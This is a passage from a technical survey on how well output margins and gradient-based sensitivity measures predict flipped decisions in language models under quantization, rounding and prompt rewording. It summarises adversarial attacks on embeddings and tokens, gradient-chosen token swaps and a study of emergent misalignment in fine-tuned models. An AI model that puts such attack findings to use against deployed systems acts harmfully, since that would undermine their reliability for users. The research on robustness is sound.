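Where the error arises also matters, since the margin is the natural measure for noise from the final multiplication. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* roughly estimates that this multiplication causes 98% of the logit error. Repeating it in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the margin was below 0.001 raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63%. Repeating it at every step raised the share to only 60%, whereas running the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic raised it to 88%. Errors from earlier layers must therefore matter more than the estimate suggests.

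### Compression and the noise formula

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which changes all of them slightly and usually disturbs the output more than rounding during a run does. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied its effect on reward models, which score responses so that a system can choose the better one. Here the margin $m$ is the difference between the scores of two responses, and a flip means that quantization changes which response scores higher.

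If quantization adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the margin, the probability of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This has the same form as the formula for random noise in the section on flip distances. A comparison flips 2.3% of the time when its margin is twice $\sigma$.

Shewale and colleagues tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four ways of quantizing them to 4 bits. Quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. These changes often didn't show up in the accuracy. One model's accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38% even though 119 of its decisions changed, because 60 went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

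In the 30 combinations of model and method analysed, 88.9 to 100% of flips had a margin below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted too many flips every time, typically by 20 to 45%. This may be partly because quantization also shrinks large margins, which increases $\sigma$ without reversing any decision. But a version of the formula that treats shrinkage separately was better in only 17 of the 30 cases.

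The formula was less reliable for language models that judge by answering "A" or "B". It underestimated the flip rate in two of six cases and overestimated it in the other four. It predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions would flip under a simple rounding method, but 37.6% did. For Qwen2.5-7B under another method, it predicted 4.34% and the actual rate was 4.79%. The judges' decisions sometimes flipped at margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where Gaussian noise almost never causes a flip.

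The noise width $\sigma$ is more useful for comparing models than for ranking comparisons within one. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the margins fell from 0.34 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.10 at 8 billion, and the share of decisions within $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Within a model, $\sigma$ is the same for every comparison, so $|m|/\sigma$ ranks comparisons exactly as $|m|$ does, with an AUROC of 0.927. A test of the gradient would replace the constant $\sigma$ with a value for each comparison, proportional to the length of the margin's gradient, but Shewale and colleagues did not try this.

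The margin does about as well on tokens. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compared two kernels for 8-bit models, which disagreed at 769 of 16,384 positions. The margin predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.942. The flip rate was 34% in the tenth of positions with the smallest margins and zero above a margin of about 9. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) quantized two diffusion language models to 4 bits, and the margin had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.939. The Gaussian curve, with a noise width fitted to the data, differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points.

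Among predictions with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in the first diffusion model and 51% in the second. Predictions near a tie flip about half the time because the noise is as likely to widen the margin as to narrow it. No measure of sensitivity can predict which of them will flip without information about the direction of the noise.

### Counting flips without a fitted constant

We can extend the argument from single predictions to the flip rate of a whole text. Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of steps per unit of margin. If a disturbance moves margins by $|\Delta m|$, a share of about $\rho\,|\Delta m|$ of steps is close enough to a tie to flip. Only half of the movements go towards the tie, and so

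$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|.$$

For example, if 2% of steps have a margin below 0.1, the density of margins near zero is about 0.2. Compression that moves margins by 0.1 on average should flip about 1% of predictions.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* tested this formula on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09 for each of five sets of texts, with no constant fitted to the flips. The formula assumes that half of the movements go towards the tie, and the median share was 50.4%. But measuring $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ requires running the compressed model, and anyone who runs it can count the flips directly. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the flip rate, in terms of the number of near-ties and the average movement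 of the margin, than for predicting it.

The paper also explains why the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of compression damage, is a poor guide to flips. The divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, while the margin moves in proportion to the disturbance, so the flip rate follows the square root of the divergence. Reports usually average the divergence over tokens before anyone takes the root. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.04 at every token, and another has 0.4 at one token in ten and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.04, but the average square root is 0.2 for the first and 0.063 for the second, so we would expect about three times as many flips in the first. The ratio of the flip rate to the root of the average divergence varied about fourfold across models and texts.

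Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the disturbance at each token. The flip rate divided by the total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. This pattern is empirical and isn't guaranteed to hold. The paper also proves an upper limit on the flip rate for a given total variation, and the typical copy's flip rate was only 16% of that limit.

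In the same paper, the compression methods moved the margin about as much as random Gaussian noise in the weights did for the same overall divergence, with ratios of 0.915 to 1.005. Ordinary compression therefore isn't biased toward the worst direction, and a measure based on the average direction should suit it better than the spectral norm does.

### From one token to a whole answer

A low flip rate per step can still change most long answers. At the rates in *MarginGate*, a 250-token answer would have a 53 to 96% chance of containing at least one flip if flips were independent. After the first flip, the model continues from different text, so later tokens can differ even without further numerical noise.

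Many of these differences are harmless. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compared the two formats on programming problems and found that Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text for only 26.2% of them, but the programs passed or failed alike for 97.6%. On GSM8K, however, the same model answered 19 of 100 problems correctly in only one of the two formats, even though its overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 27% and 28%.

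Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, followed such changes through a simulated committee in which five copies of Qwen2.5-7B discussed a health-financing policy for 20 rounds. At selected tokens, they pushed a late hidden state once and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The pushes ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the hidden state's length, and control runs had no push.

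The text changed in 604 of 5,120 runs at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 runs at high-margin tokens. More than half of the 604 changes came from the longest pushes, which do not resemble rounding errors. Without the two largest push sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin runs and none of 1,920 high-margin runs. The low-margin runs also covered only ten token positions, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of runs. Results were similar in five other policy scenarios, where the text changed in 542 of 3,640 low-margin runs and 3 of 1,820 high-margin runs.

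Pushing along the gradient in the direction that reduced the margin changed the text in 43.3% of runs, while pushes of the same size in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. This confirms that the gradient points towards the decision boundary. Because each comparison used the same token for both directions, the results don't show whether the gradient's length helps to identify fragile tokens.

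Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the changed low-margin runs to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all of them, but only three ended in a different decision. The margin helps predict whether the wording will change, but the effect on the decision depends on how the other agents respond to the new wording.

### Does the gradient add anything?

We know of no study that tests whether using the gradient or the Jacobian norm predicts flips caused by rounding, batching or compression better than the margin alone in an ordinary language model. The closest evidence is from diffusion models, where Du and Ma found that dividing the margin by the gradient norm helped a little for perturbations along the gradient but not consistently for random ones.

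The results above suggest that any gain would be small, because the margin already has an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, the noise varies little between steps, and the outcomes of near-ties are almost random. The most promising measure is the exact flip distance at the final hidden state. An error that reaches that state from earlier layers moves the margin in proportion to $\lVert w_k - w_j\rVert$, so two tokens with similar rows should flip less often than their margin suggests. Comparing the AUROC of the margin with that of the margin divided by the distance between the rows would test this, and would need no new runs if the experimenters recorded the margin, the two leading tokens and whether the prediction flipped.

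### When the disturbance is large

As compression gets stronger, the margin over the runner-up explains flips less well. In the study of 802 copies, flips to a token other than the runner-up grew faster than the square root of the divergence in all 42 combinations of model and text examined. The exact flip condition still covers these cases because it includes every rival token. At 2 bits per weight, 94 to 100% of predictions changed, leaving few or no unchanged predictions to rank against the flipped ones.

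*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) shows that, in a small model that chooses among fixed options, the original margins predict the new ones less well at lower precision. At 8 bits, a linear fit to the original margins predicted the new ones almost perfectly ($R^2 = 1.00$). At 3 bits, $R^2$ was 0.39 and margins had fallen by about 1.2 on average. The fit still predicted the overall flip rate to within 1.3 percentage points, so forecasting the flip rate well doesn't guarantee identifying which predictions flip.

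Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, found a similar split under much heavier damage. They pruned, quantized or randomly damaged eight models and tested them on 16 tasks. A task's average margin, measured on the intact model, explained a median of 63% of the variation in how early the task failed. But for individual facts, such as a country's capital, the margin correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.13) with whether the model retained that fact after compression.

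A direct measurement of robustness did much better. Wang and Bagci damaged the models at random in several ways and recorded how often each fact survived. This survival rate correlated with survival under compression at 0.58 to 0.71, and at 0.51 to 0.63 after they controlled for the margin and for how common the answer was in training text. Sensitivity can therefore contain information that the margin lacks, at least when the disturbance is large. However, they measured the survival rate by repeatedly damaging the weights by finite amounts, and a derivative with respect to a hidden state may not capture the same information.

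## Whether the measures predict flips when a prompt is reworded

Replacing "\$5" with "5 dollars" in a word problem makes no difference to a reader, but it changes the model's tokens and therefore every later hidden state. These changes are far larger than rounding errors and not random in direction, so a derivative at a single point may describe their effect poorly. Liu and colleagues derive the Token Constraint Bound for small changes to the hidden state, but they also use it to choose prompts that should withstand rewording.

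### From small vectors to whole words

Any edit to a text changes at least one whole token. In BERT-tiny, swapping a token for its nearest neighbor moves the embedding by at least 0.030 in the maximum norm. The typical distance is 0.106, about 50 times the radius of 0.002 that Zhang and colleagues certify. For 80% of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, the distance is between 0.072 and 0.134.

A swap this long need not flip the prediction, because its direction wasn't chosen to cross the decision boundary. A swap can also reach only the embeddings of other tokens, a tiny fraction of the points open to a free perturbation. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measured the effect of this restriction on the language model Pythia-70M. The attacker had to make the model continue a random text with a particular random sequence of tokens.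 Freely changing the embedding of one input token was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens. When the attacker could only replace tokens, dictating one output token took about 8 replacements. The attack on embeddings therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens per input token.

Fort explains the difference by counting bits. An embedding of 512 numbers with 16 bits each gives the attacker 8,192 bits to set, while choosing one of 50,304 tokens gives about 16 bits. Controlling one bit of output took 21.7 bits of embedding but only 8.3 bits of token choice, which makes sense for a model trained on tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

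Epsilon-to-flip gives the perturbation the same freedom as Fort's attack on embeddings, so its value can be small because of a direction that no rewording produces. Fort didn't limit the length of the perturbation, though, so the experiment doesn't compare distances. In one printed example, the changes to 25 coordinates have a combined length of about 18. Fort's attack also forces the model to predict a randomly chosen token, which is much harder than flipping the prediction to any other token.

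### The case against small-vector robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took the wrong notion of robustness from image classification. In the continuous version, a model is robust if every vector within some radius of the embedded text gets the same prediction. In the discrete version, this has to hold only for vectors that correspond to words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but not the reverse, because a vector that corresponds to no word can flip the prediction and so limit the radius even if no real replacement flips it.

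They also object that neither version covers much of language. Replacing words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller". And some replacements should change the prediction. Many embeddings place "good" close to "bad", so a sentiment classifier that gave the same label throughout the neighbourhood would be wrong.

An alternative, semantic robustness, starts from a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence. A model is robust to the rule if its accuracy on the texts the rule generates is at most slightly lower than its usual accuracy. Applying the rule can change the correct label, in which case the model should change its prediction.

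To test whether robustness to small embedding changes brings semantic robustness, researchers trained small sentiment classifiers to withstand changes of up to 0.001 or 0.01 in every embedding coordinate. For fully connected networks, accuracy on sentences with mixed sentiment fell from 47% without this training to 29% and 28% with it. For convolutional networks, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 38% to 50% and 47%. Guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary networks had not learned these constructions. The test is therefore good evidence that robustness to small embedding changes doesn't teach a model to handle negation, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

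Given this objection, a large epsilon-to-flip does not guarantee that a prediction will stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Rewording may still be more likely to flip predictions on prompts with a small epsilon-to-flip.

### Measuring distance by change in meaning

One reply is to keep the derivative but measure a perturbation by how much it changes the meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) does this with a target model that makes the prediction and a reference model whose embedding distances stand for differences in meaning.

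Let $u$ be a small step in a chosen set of paraphrase directions, and let $J_M$ and $J_P$ be the Jacobians of the target's and the reference model's embeddings with respect to $u$. To first order, the step moves the two embeddings by squared distances of $u^\top A u$ and $u^\top B u$, where $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. The attackability index is the largest ratio between them:

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u}\frac{u^\top A\,u}{u^\top B\,u}.$$

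This is the largest generalised eigenvalue of $A$ and $B$. It equals the squared spectral norm of $J_M B^{-1/2}$, the target's Jacobian rescaled so that steps of equal length change the meaning equally. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the index doesn't depend on the coordinates used for $u$, which answers part of the rescaling objection to Jacobian norms.

Like any Jacobian norm, $\lambda^*$ ignores the margin, so they also derive a condition for a flip. If $m$ is the margin and $g$ its gradient with respect to $u$, the smallest change in meaning that flips the prediction is, to first order,

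$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{g^\top B^{-1} g}}.$$

If $B$ is the identity matrix, this is the linearised flip distance.

For example, suppose the margin is 1, its gradient is (−5, −1), and the reference model responds ten times as strongly to the first direction as to the second, so that $B$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The shortest step that flips the prediction is (0.19, 0.04), which has length 0.20 but changes the meaning by 1.92. The step (0.04, 0.80) also flips the prediction and is four times as long, but it changes the meaning by only 0.89. The ordinary flip distance is the length of the first step, although the second is more useful to someone looking for a paraphrase.

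The quality of the result depends on the reference model. If a direction moves the target but not the reference model, the index is infinite, and one has to drop that direction or add a small constant to $B$. The calculation is also first-order, although real paraphrases are not small steps. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari outline a test on FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, that compares the flip condition with the results of a search through generated paraphrases. As with other such searches, failing to find a flip proves little unless the candidates cover the neighbourhood closely.

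Zhang and colleagues tried another restriction, replacing the small cube around an input with the region spanned by five paraphrases. Two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer looked equally stable within the cube. But across three sets of paraphrases, the researchers could certify that the most attended token would stay the same in 43 to 57% of cases for one head and 0 to 57% for the other. The choice of region can therefore change which parts of a model look robust, though this test measured attention, not predictions.

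### How often rewording changes the answer

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded 677 GSM8K problems by changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers. They counted a flip when the model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

| Model | New names | New number format | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
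| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are high for such small edits. They leave out changes from wrong to right, so they don't show how much of the effect is lost accuracy and how much is answers flipping in both directions.

To explain the flips, Han and colleagues decoded the hidden states of every layer into probabilities and measured how far these diverged between the original and reworded prompts. Their Cascading Amplification Index is the share of layers, after the two prompts' top tokens first differ, in which the divergence grows. It predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. The index ignores how much the divergence grows, which may be one reason it predicts poorly. Computing it also requires running both prompts, so it can't be used to predict a flip before the reworded prompt is run.

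Flip rates depend heavily on the model and the test. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a flip rate of only 0.16% for MedGemma 4B on one set of paraphrased medical questions. *PSF-Med* (2026) collected 158 clear flips by the same model on yes-or-no questions about medical images. In every case, the embeddings of the question and its paraphrase had a similarity above 0.95, so high similarity doesn't rule out a flip. One internal feature, which responds to formal clinical language but not to casual phrasing, was consistently among those that changed most.

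### The closest test of the linearised flip distance

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a derivative can predict which rewordings cause errors. They rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways and, for each model, kept the questions it had answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewordings (8.1%), and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%). Some rewordings may have changed the task. An AI-assisted check of 600 pairs rejected every example of three of the six kinds, but excluding the rejected pairs had little effect on how well the main score predicted failures.

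At layer 32 of Qwen's 64 layers, they computed the gradient of the margin over each wrong option with respect to the last position's hidden state. They also recorded the displacement $\delta$ that the rewording caused there. Their score is the share of the margin that the displacement should use up, according to the linear estimate:

$$R = \max_j \frac{-\nabla m_j^\top \delta}{m_j}.$$

A value of $R$ above 1 predicts a flip, but such values almost never occurred, despite the 193 failures. Used as a ranking score, $R$ had an AUROC of 0.683, well below the 0.869 of the original margin alone.

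This is not quite a test of the linearised flip distance $\hat\varepsilon$, because $\hat\varepsilon$ assumes the worst direction and $R$ uses the actual one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $R$ is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert/\hat\varepsilon$. Comparing $\lVert\delta\rVert$ with $\hat\varepsilon$ would therefore predict at least as many flips, but Hu and colleagues don't report how well this ranks rewordings. Still, $R$ uses more information about each rewording than $\hat\varepsilon$ does and did worse than the margin, which is a bad sign for $\hat\varepsilon$ because it is based on the same gradients.

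Curvature may not be the only reason for the failure. A rewording also changes the hidden states at other positions, and these changes affect the last position through attention in later layers. The linear estimate at one position leaves out this effect.

The derivative was much more accurate later in the network. On 601 reworded questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading comprehension, rewording changed the margin over the strongest rival by 1.15 on average. Copying only the last position's state at layer 54 from the reworded prompt into the original changed it by 0.90. The linear estimate of the effect of copying was off by 0.18, while the effect of copying differed from the full effect of rewording by 0.39. Leaving out the other positions therefore caused more error than curvature did.

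The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.954, and a score combining it with two measures of size had 0.974. Adding the linear estimate at layer 54 to that score raised its AUROC to 1.000, but this result depends on only 14 failures. By layer 54 the model has also done most of its computation on the reworded prompt, so the estimate helps explain a flip but is of little use for forecasting one.

### Why size is not enough

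The two measures of size in that score are the length of the displacement when it enters a range of layers and the factor by which it grows there. On the MMLU questions, combining them with the margin gave an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for the margin alone. This advantage didn't always carry over to other datasets. When Hu and colleagues applied the score fitted on MMLU to ReClor, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.926, below the margin's 0.956.

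The next experiment tested whether direction matters when these sizes stay fixed. It used 44 questions, each with one rewording that Qwen got wrong and another that it got right. Between layers 52 and 54, a displacement changes partly along its own direction and partly at right angles to it. The experiment replaced the direction of the right-angle part in the failed rewording with that from the successful one, keeping both parts the same size. This corrected 33 of the 44 answers (75%), while random directions with the same angle of rotation corrected about 39%. The opposite swap turned 34% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with about 1% for the random controls.

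Direction therefore affects the answer in a way that no combination of these sizes can capture. The high success rate of random directions suggests that some failures depend on a particular harmful direction, so replacing it with almost any other direction helps. In a separate experiment, moving failed states halfway back towards the state for the original question corrected 51% of them, while random pushes of the same length corrected 3%. The Frobenius norm describes the average effect over all directions, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a meaningful change.

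No single direction was harmful for all prompts. Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

Token swaps also have a larger effect when the replacements are chosen than when they are random. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the gradient at each selected token to list the 50 replacements with the largest estimated increase in the model's loss, then tried them and kept the one that raised the loss most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.92 to 11.03 with chosen tokens and to 8.52 with random ones. The generated text also changed more with chosen tokens, with an edit distance of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for random ones, on a scale from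 0 to 1. All six models they tested showed both differences.

Most of this advantage seems to come from trying the candidates rather than from the gradient's ranking. When Chan and colleagues considered only the replacement that the gradient ranked first, the loss was 8.91, not far above the random control. The comparison is inexact because they made a replacement only if it raised the loss, so the number of edits may differ. Still, the result fits the distances in BERT-tiny, where another token is usually too far away for a linear estimate to be accurate.

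*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares distance with direction for a different outcome, the harmfulness of a model's answers. The models studied give harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Appending a few random tokens to a question could change how harmful the answers were by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale.

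They tried to predict these changes from the original model's activations. The distance from the average activation on the harmful training data correlated at −0.12 to −0.06 with the harmfulness of the answers when they appended tokens, and at −0.23 to +0.07 when they paraphrased the questions. A direction fitted to separate data did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. These correlations use averages over groups of prompts, which usually makes them stronger than correlations for single prompts.

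For questions with different meanings, the same kind of distance worked well, with an average correlation of −0.73. It predicted which questions would get harmful answers, but not which version of a given question would. This distance is measured from the training data, not the original prompt, so the result is only an indirect argument against epsilon-to-flip.

### Whether reasoning steps dampen a rewording

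A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to recover from an unfortunate wording, or to build on a mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, represent each reasoning step as a function of the previous hidden state and the input. They assume that a step multiplies a difference in the hidden state by at most $\gamma$, and that a difference in the input adds at most $C$ times its length. After $K$ steps, an input perturbation $\delta$ changes the hidden state by at most

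$$\left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K)\right)\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

where $A$ is the largest amplification in the first step. If $\gamma$ is below 1, this approaches $C\lVert\delta\rVert/(1-\gamma)$. The limit is above zero because the model reads the perturbed input again at every step, so even endless reasoning cannot guarantee that the perturbation disappears.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more steps reduce the bound, but under their definitions more steps increase it. The first step starts from a hidden state of zero in both cases, so $A$ is at most $C$ and the bound rises towards its limit. For example, with $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is 1 after the first step, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it approaches 2.

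Their experiments could still show that reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent, but greater accuracy would also do this, since a model that is right more often will give the same answer more often. They used many prompts for each question and measured how much a model's answers varied, from 0 for complete agreement to 1. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37 with 46% accuracy, and a version trained to reason at length scored 0.16 with 65% accuracy.

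For a simplified attention layer, they prove that the guaranteed tolerance shrinks as the vectors get longer. That layer omits normalisation, though, and in real models normalisation makes a perturbation of fixed length matter less when the hidden state is longer. They then choose prompts by maximising the estimated tolerance and report consistent improvements over earlier methods of prompt optimisation. As with Liu and colleagues' prompts, better results would show that the estimated tolerance measures resistance to rewording only if simpler selection methods, such as taking the prompt with the widest margin, did worse.

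### How much one number can explain

The margin, the Jacobian norm and epsilon-to-flip of the original prompt can help identify fragile questions, but they cannot predict which rewording of a question will flip the answer because they do not depend on the rewording.

The counts from Hu and colleagues let us estimate how much this matters. Of the 399 questions that Qwen answered correctly, 93 failed under at least one of the six rewordings. Suppose a score identified these 93 questions perfectly but treated them all alike. Of the 2,201 rewordings that Qwen still answered correctly, 1,836 belong to the other questions and 365 to these, so the AUROC would be

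$$\frac{1836 + \tfrac12\cdot 365}{2201} \approx 0.92.$$

We estimate that the score would reach about 0.95 if it also ranked the 93 questions by their number of failures. The margin's 0.869 is most of the way from chance to this limit. A better measure of the original prompt could improve on the margin, and there is probably more room to do so for Gemma, where the margin reached 0.787.

Such scores do no better than chance at predicting which rewordings of the same question will fail. Displacement and growth factor do better, but computing either requires running the reworded prompt. Hu and colleagues compared 625 pairs, each with one failed and one successful rewording of the same question. The failed rewording had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger growth factor in 78%. Combining the two measures identified the failed rewording in 81% of pairs.

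*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) suggests that, for physics problems, the hidden state of the original prompt adds little information to that in the output. The researchers wrote each problem in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, or in the units. They called a problem sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and another. Half of the 140 problems were sensitive for Qwen2.5 7B and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 25 were sensitive for both.

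A linear classifier trained on Qwen's hidden states predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760 using the average of the states for all four versions of a problem, and 0.747 using the states for one version. A classifier based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727, which Mishra and colleagues consider comparable to the first result. "Sensitive" here means that the model lost confidence, and its answer often stayed right.

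We know of no study that computes epsilon-to-flip for the prompts of an ordinary language model and checks whether the answers with the smallest values are the ones that flip under rewording. The closest is the test at layer 32, where the derivative did worse than the margin. Datta and colleagues compared flips caused by word substitutions with a Fisher eigenvalue, but not with the flip distance. The data from Hu and colleagues would allow a direct test of whether the linearised flip distance, computed for the 399 original questions, identifies the 93 fragile ones better than the margin does.

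## Whether local sensitivity predicts wrong answers

A flip is a response to a disturbance, so measures of sensitivity have an obvious connection with flips. A wrong answer needs no disturbance. If sensitivity predicts wrong answers, the reason must lie in how models make mistakes. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Models give wrong answers when their computation is uncertain, for example when they guess or only half remember a fact.
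2. A small perturbation easily changes the result of an uncertain computation.
3. High sensitivity is therefore a sign of a wrong answer.

Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, notes that researchers often treat confident errors as fragile in this way, and disputes it.

### Where the argument is weak

A model trained on many repetitions of a false claim can repeat it with high confidence. Okutomi had GPT-4.1 mini answer 532 yes-or-no factual questions and state how likely it was to be right. It got 36.1% of them wrong, and 58% of those errors (21.1% of all questions) came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Stated confidence can differ from the softmax probability, but *CrossHallu* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token probabilities, which suggested that confident wrong answers were more common than uncertain ones for some models.

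A model can also be uncertain about a word without being sensitive to small perturbations there. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle in which football players swap positions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, with a probability of 0.773, when the correct word was "right", which had a probability of 0.222. It later began its closing sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, just ahead of "After" at 0.222. Slight noise in the embeddings moved "left" to 0.696 and "right" to 0.295, but moved "At" only to 0.248 and "After" only to 0.219.

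The noise took 0.39 off the margin of "left", which was 1.25, but hardly changed the margin of "At", which was 0.13. If the margins kept shrinking at these rates, "left" would lose its lead after about three times as much noise and "At" only after more than ten times as much, even though "At" started with a margin about a tenth the size. Sensitivity might therefore separate uncertainty between two claims from uncertainty between two wordings, which the output probabilities alone can't do, and this is the best reason to expect it to help predict wrong answers.

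Part of the link between uncertainty and sensitivity is simple arithmetic. If two tokens share all the probability, and the top one has probability $p$ and margin $m$, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

With the same margin gradient, the log-probability of a prediction with $p = 0.6$ is 40 times as sensitive as that of a prediction with $p = 0.99$. A score based on changes in log-probability therefore depends partly on the model's confidence, and may predict errors for that reason alone.

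The argument also holds only if right answers are mostly insensitive. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and all 20 are sensitive, but so are half of the 80 right ones. Then only a third of the sensitive answers are wrong. Right answers can be sensitive for good reasons. For example, the product of 17 and 23 should depend on every digit. Wen and colleagues suggest that sensitive tokens often carry information from earlier reasoning steps.

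### What a fair test needs

Testing whether local sensitivity predicts wrong answers requires measuring a model's sensitivity and labelling the same model's answers as right or wrong. Checking whether an answer changes when the problem is reworded can't replace the labels, because a model may repeat a misconception in every wording. Labels can also be wrong. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) gives an example of a confident error where the question asks what certificate people often earn after graduating from high school. The reference answer is "elementary school education certificate", so the model's answer, "GED" (a US high-school equivalency certificate), is counted as wrong.

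Researchers should choose the layer, the noise level and any threshold on some tasks and report results on others. Otherwise, they may pick settings that happen to suit the test questions.

The comparison should include the margin, the entropy and the top probability, all computed at the same tokens as the sensitivity, because these are strong baselines. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), the log-probabilities of generated tokens predicted false answers better on all three datasets than features based on how often the words occur in the training data.

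Even the length of an answer can predict hallucinations well, though not on every dataset. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared 46 estimators. The number of output tokens had an average AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth, which tests answers based on supplied documents, but only 0.49, about chance, on LongWiki.

Sensitivity overlaps with confidence, so a useful sensitivity measure should predict wrong answers better when combined with the margin than the margin does alone, or separate right from wrong answers that have the same margin. A high AUROC for sensitivity alone doesn't show either, and none of the studies below tests for them.

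### Confident errors that are no more sensitive

For each of three models, Okutomi compared questions the model answered confidently and correctly with questions it answered confidently but wrongly. Okutomi added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate of the input embeddings, 40 times per question. The score was the distance the final hidden state moved, divided by the length of the noise vector. For small noise, this score is roughly proportional to the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the embeddings to the final hidden state.

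| Model | Extra sensitivity of confidently wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.2% | −2.8 to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | +6.1% | −1.0 to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.4% | −5.9 to +6.9% |

Okutomi treated differences within 10% as negligible. By this standard, the Llama and Qwen results show no meaningful difference, and the DeepSeek result is inconclusive. In two smaller models, TinyLlama 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, confidently wrong answers were slightly less sensitive than right ones, by at most 2 to 3%.

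The paper doesn't report AUROC, but we can estimate it from the intervals. If the test used all 112 confidently wrong questions and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is between 0.50 and 0.55 for the three larger models.

Varying the noise from 0.0025 to 0.05 made little difference for DeepSeek and Qwen. Okutomi also rewrote questions without changing their meaning and measured the relative shift of the final hidden state. The shift averaged 0.285 for right answers and 0.307 for wrong ones in DeepSeek, and 0.196 and 0.221 in Qwen. Okutomi considers these gaps small too, but Qwen's is 13% of the value for right answers, which exceeds the 10% limit used for the noise test, and Okutomi gives no intervals for it.

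The labels have a more serious problem. The paper describes only GPT-4.1 mini's answers to these questions, so the groups seem to contain that model's right and wrong answers, while the sensitivities were measured on other models. If DeepSeek were wrong on 60% of the questions that GPT-4.1 mini got confidently wrong, and on 20% of those it got confidently right, a measured difference of 6.1% would correspond to a true difference of about 16% between DeepSeek's own wrong and right answers.

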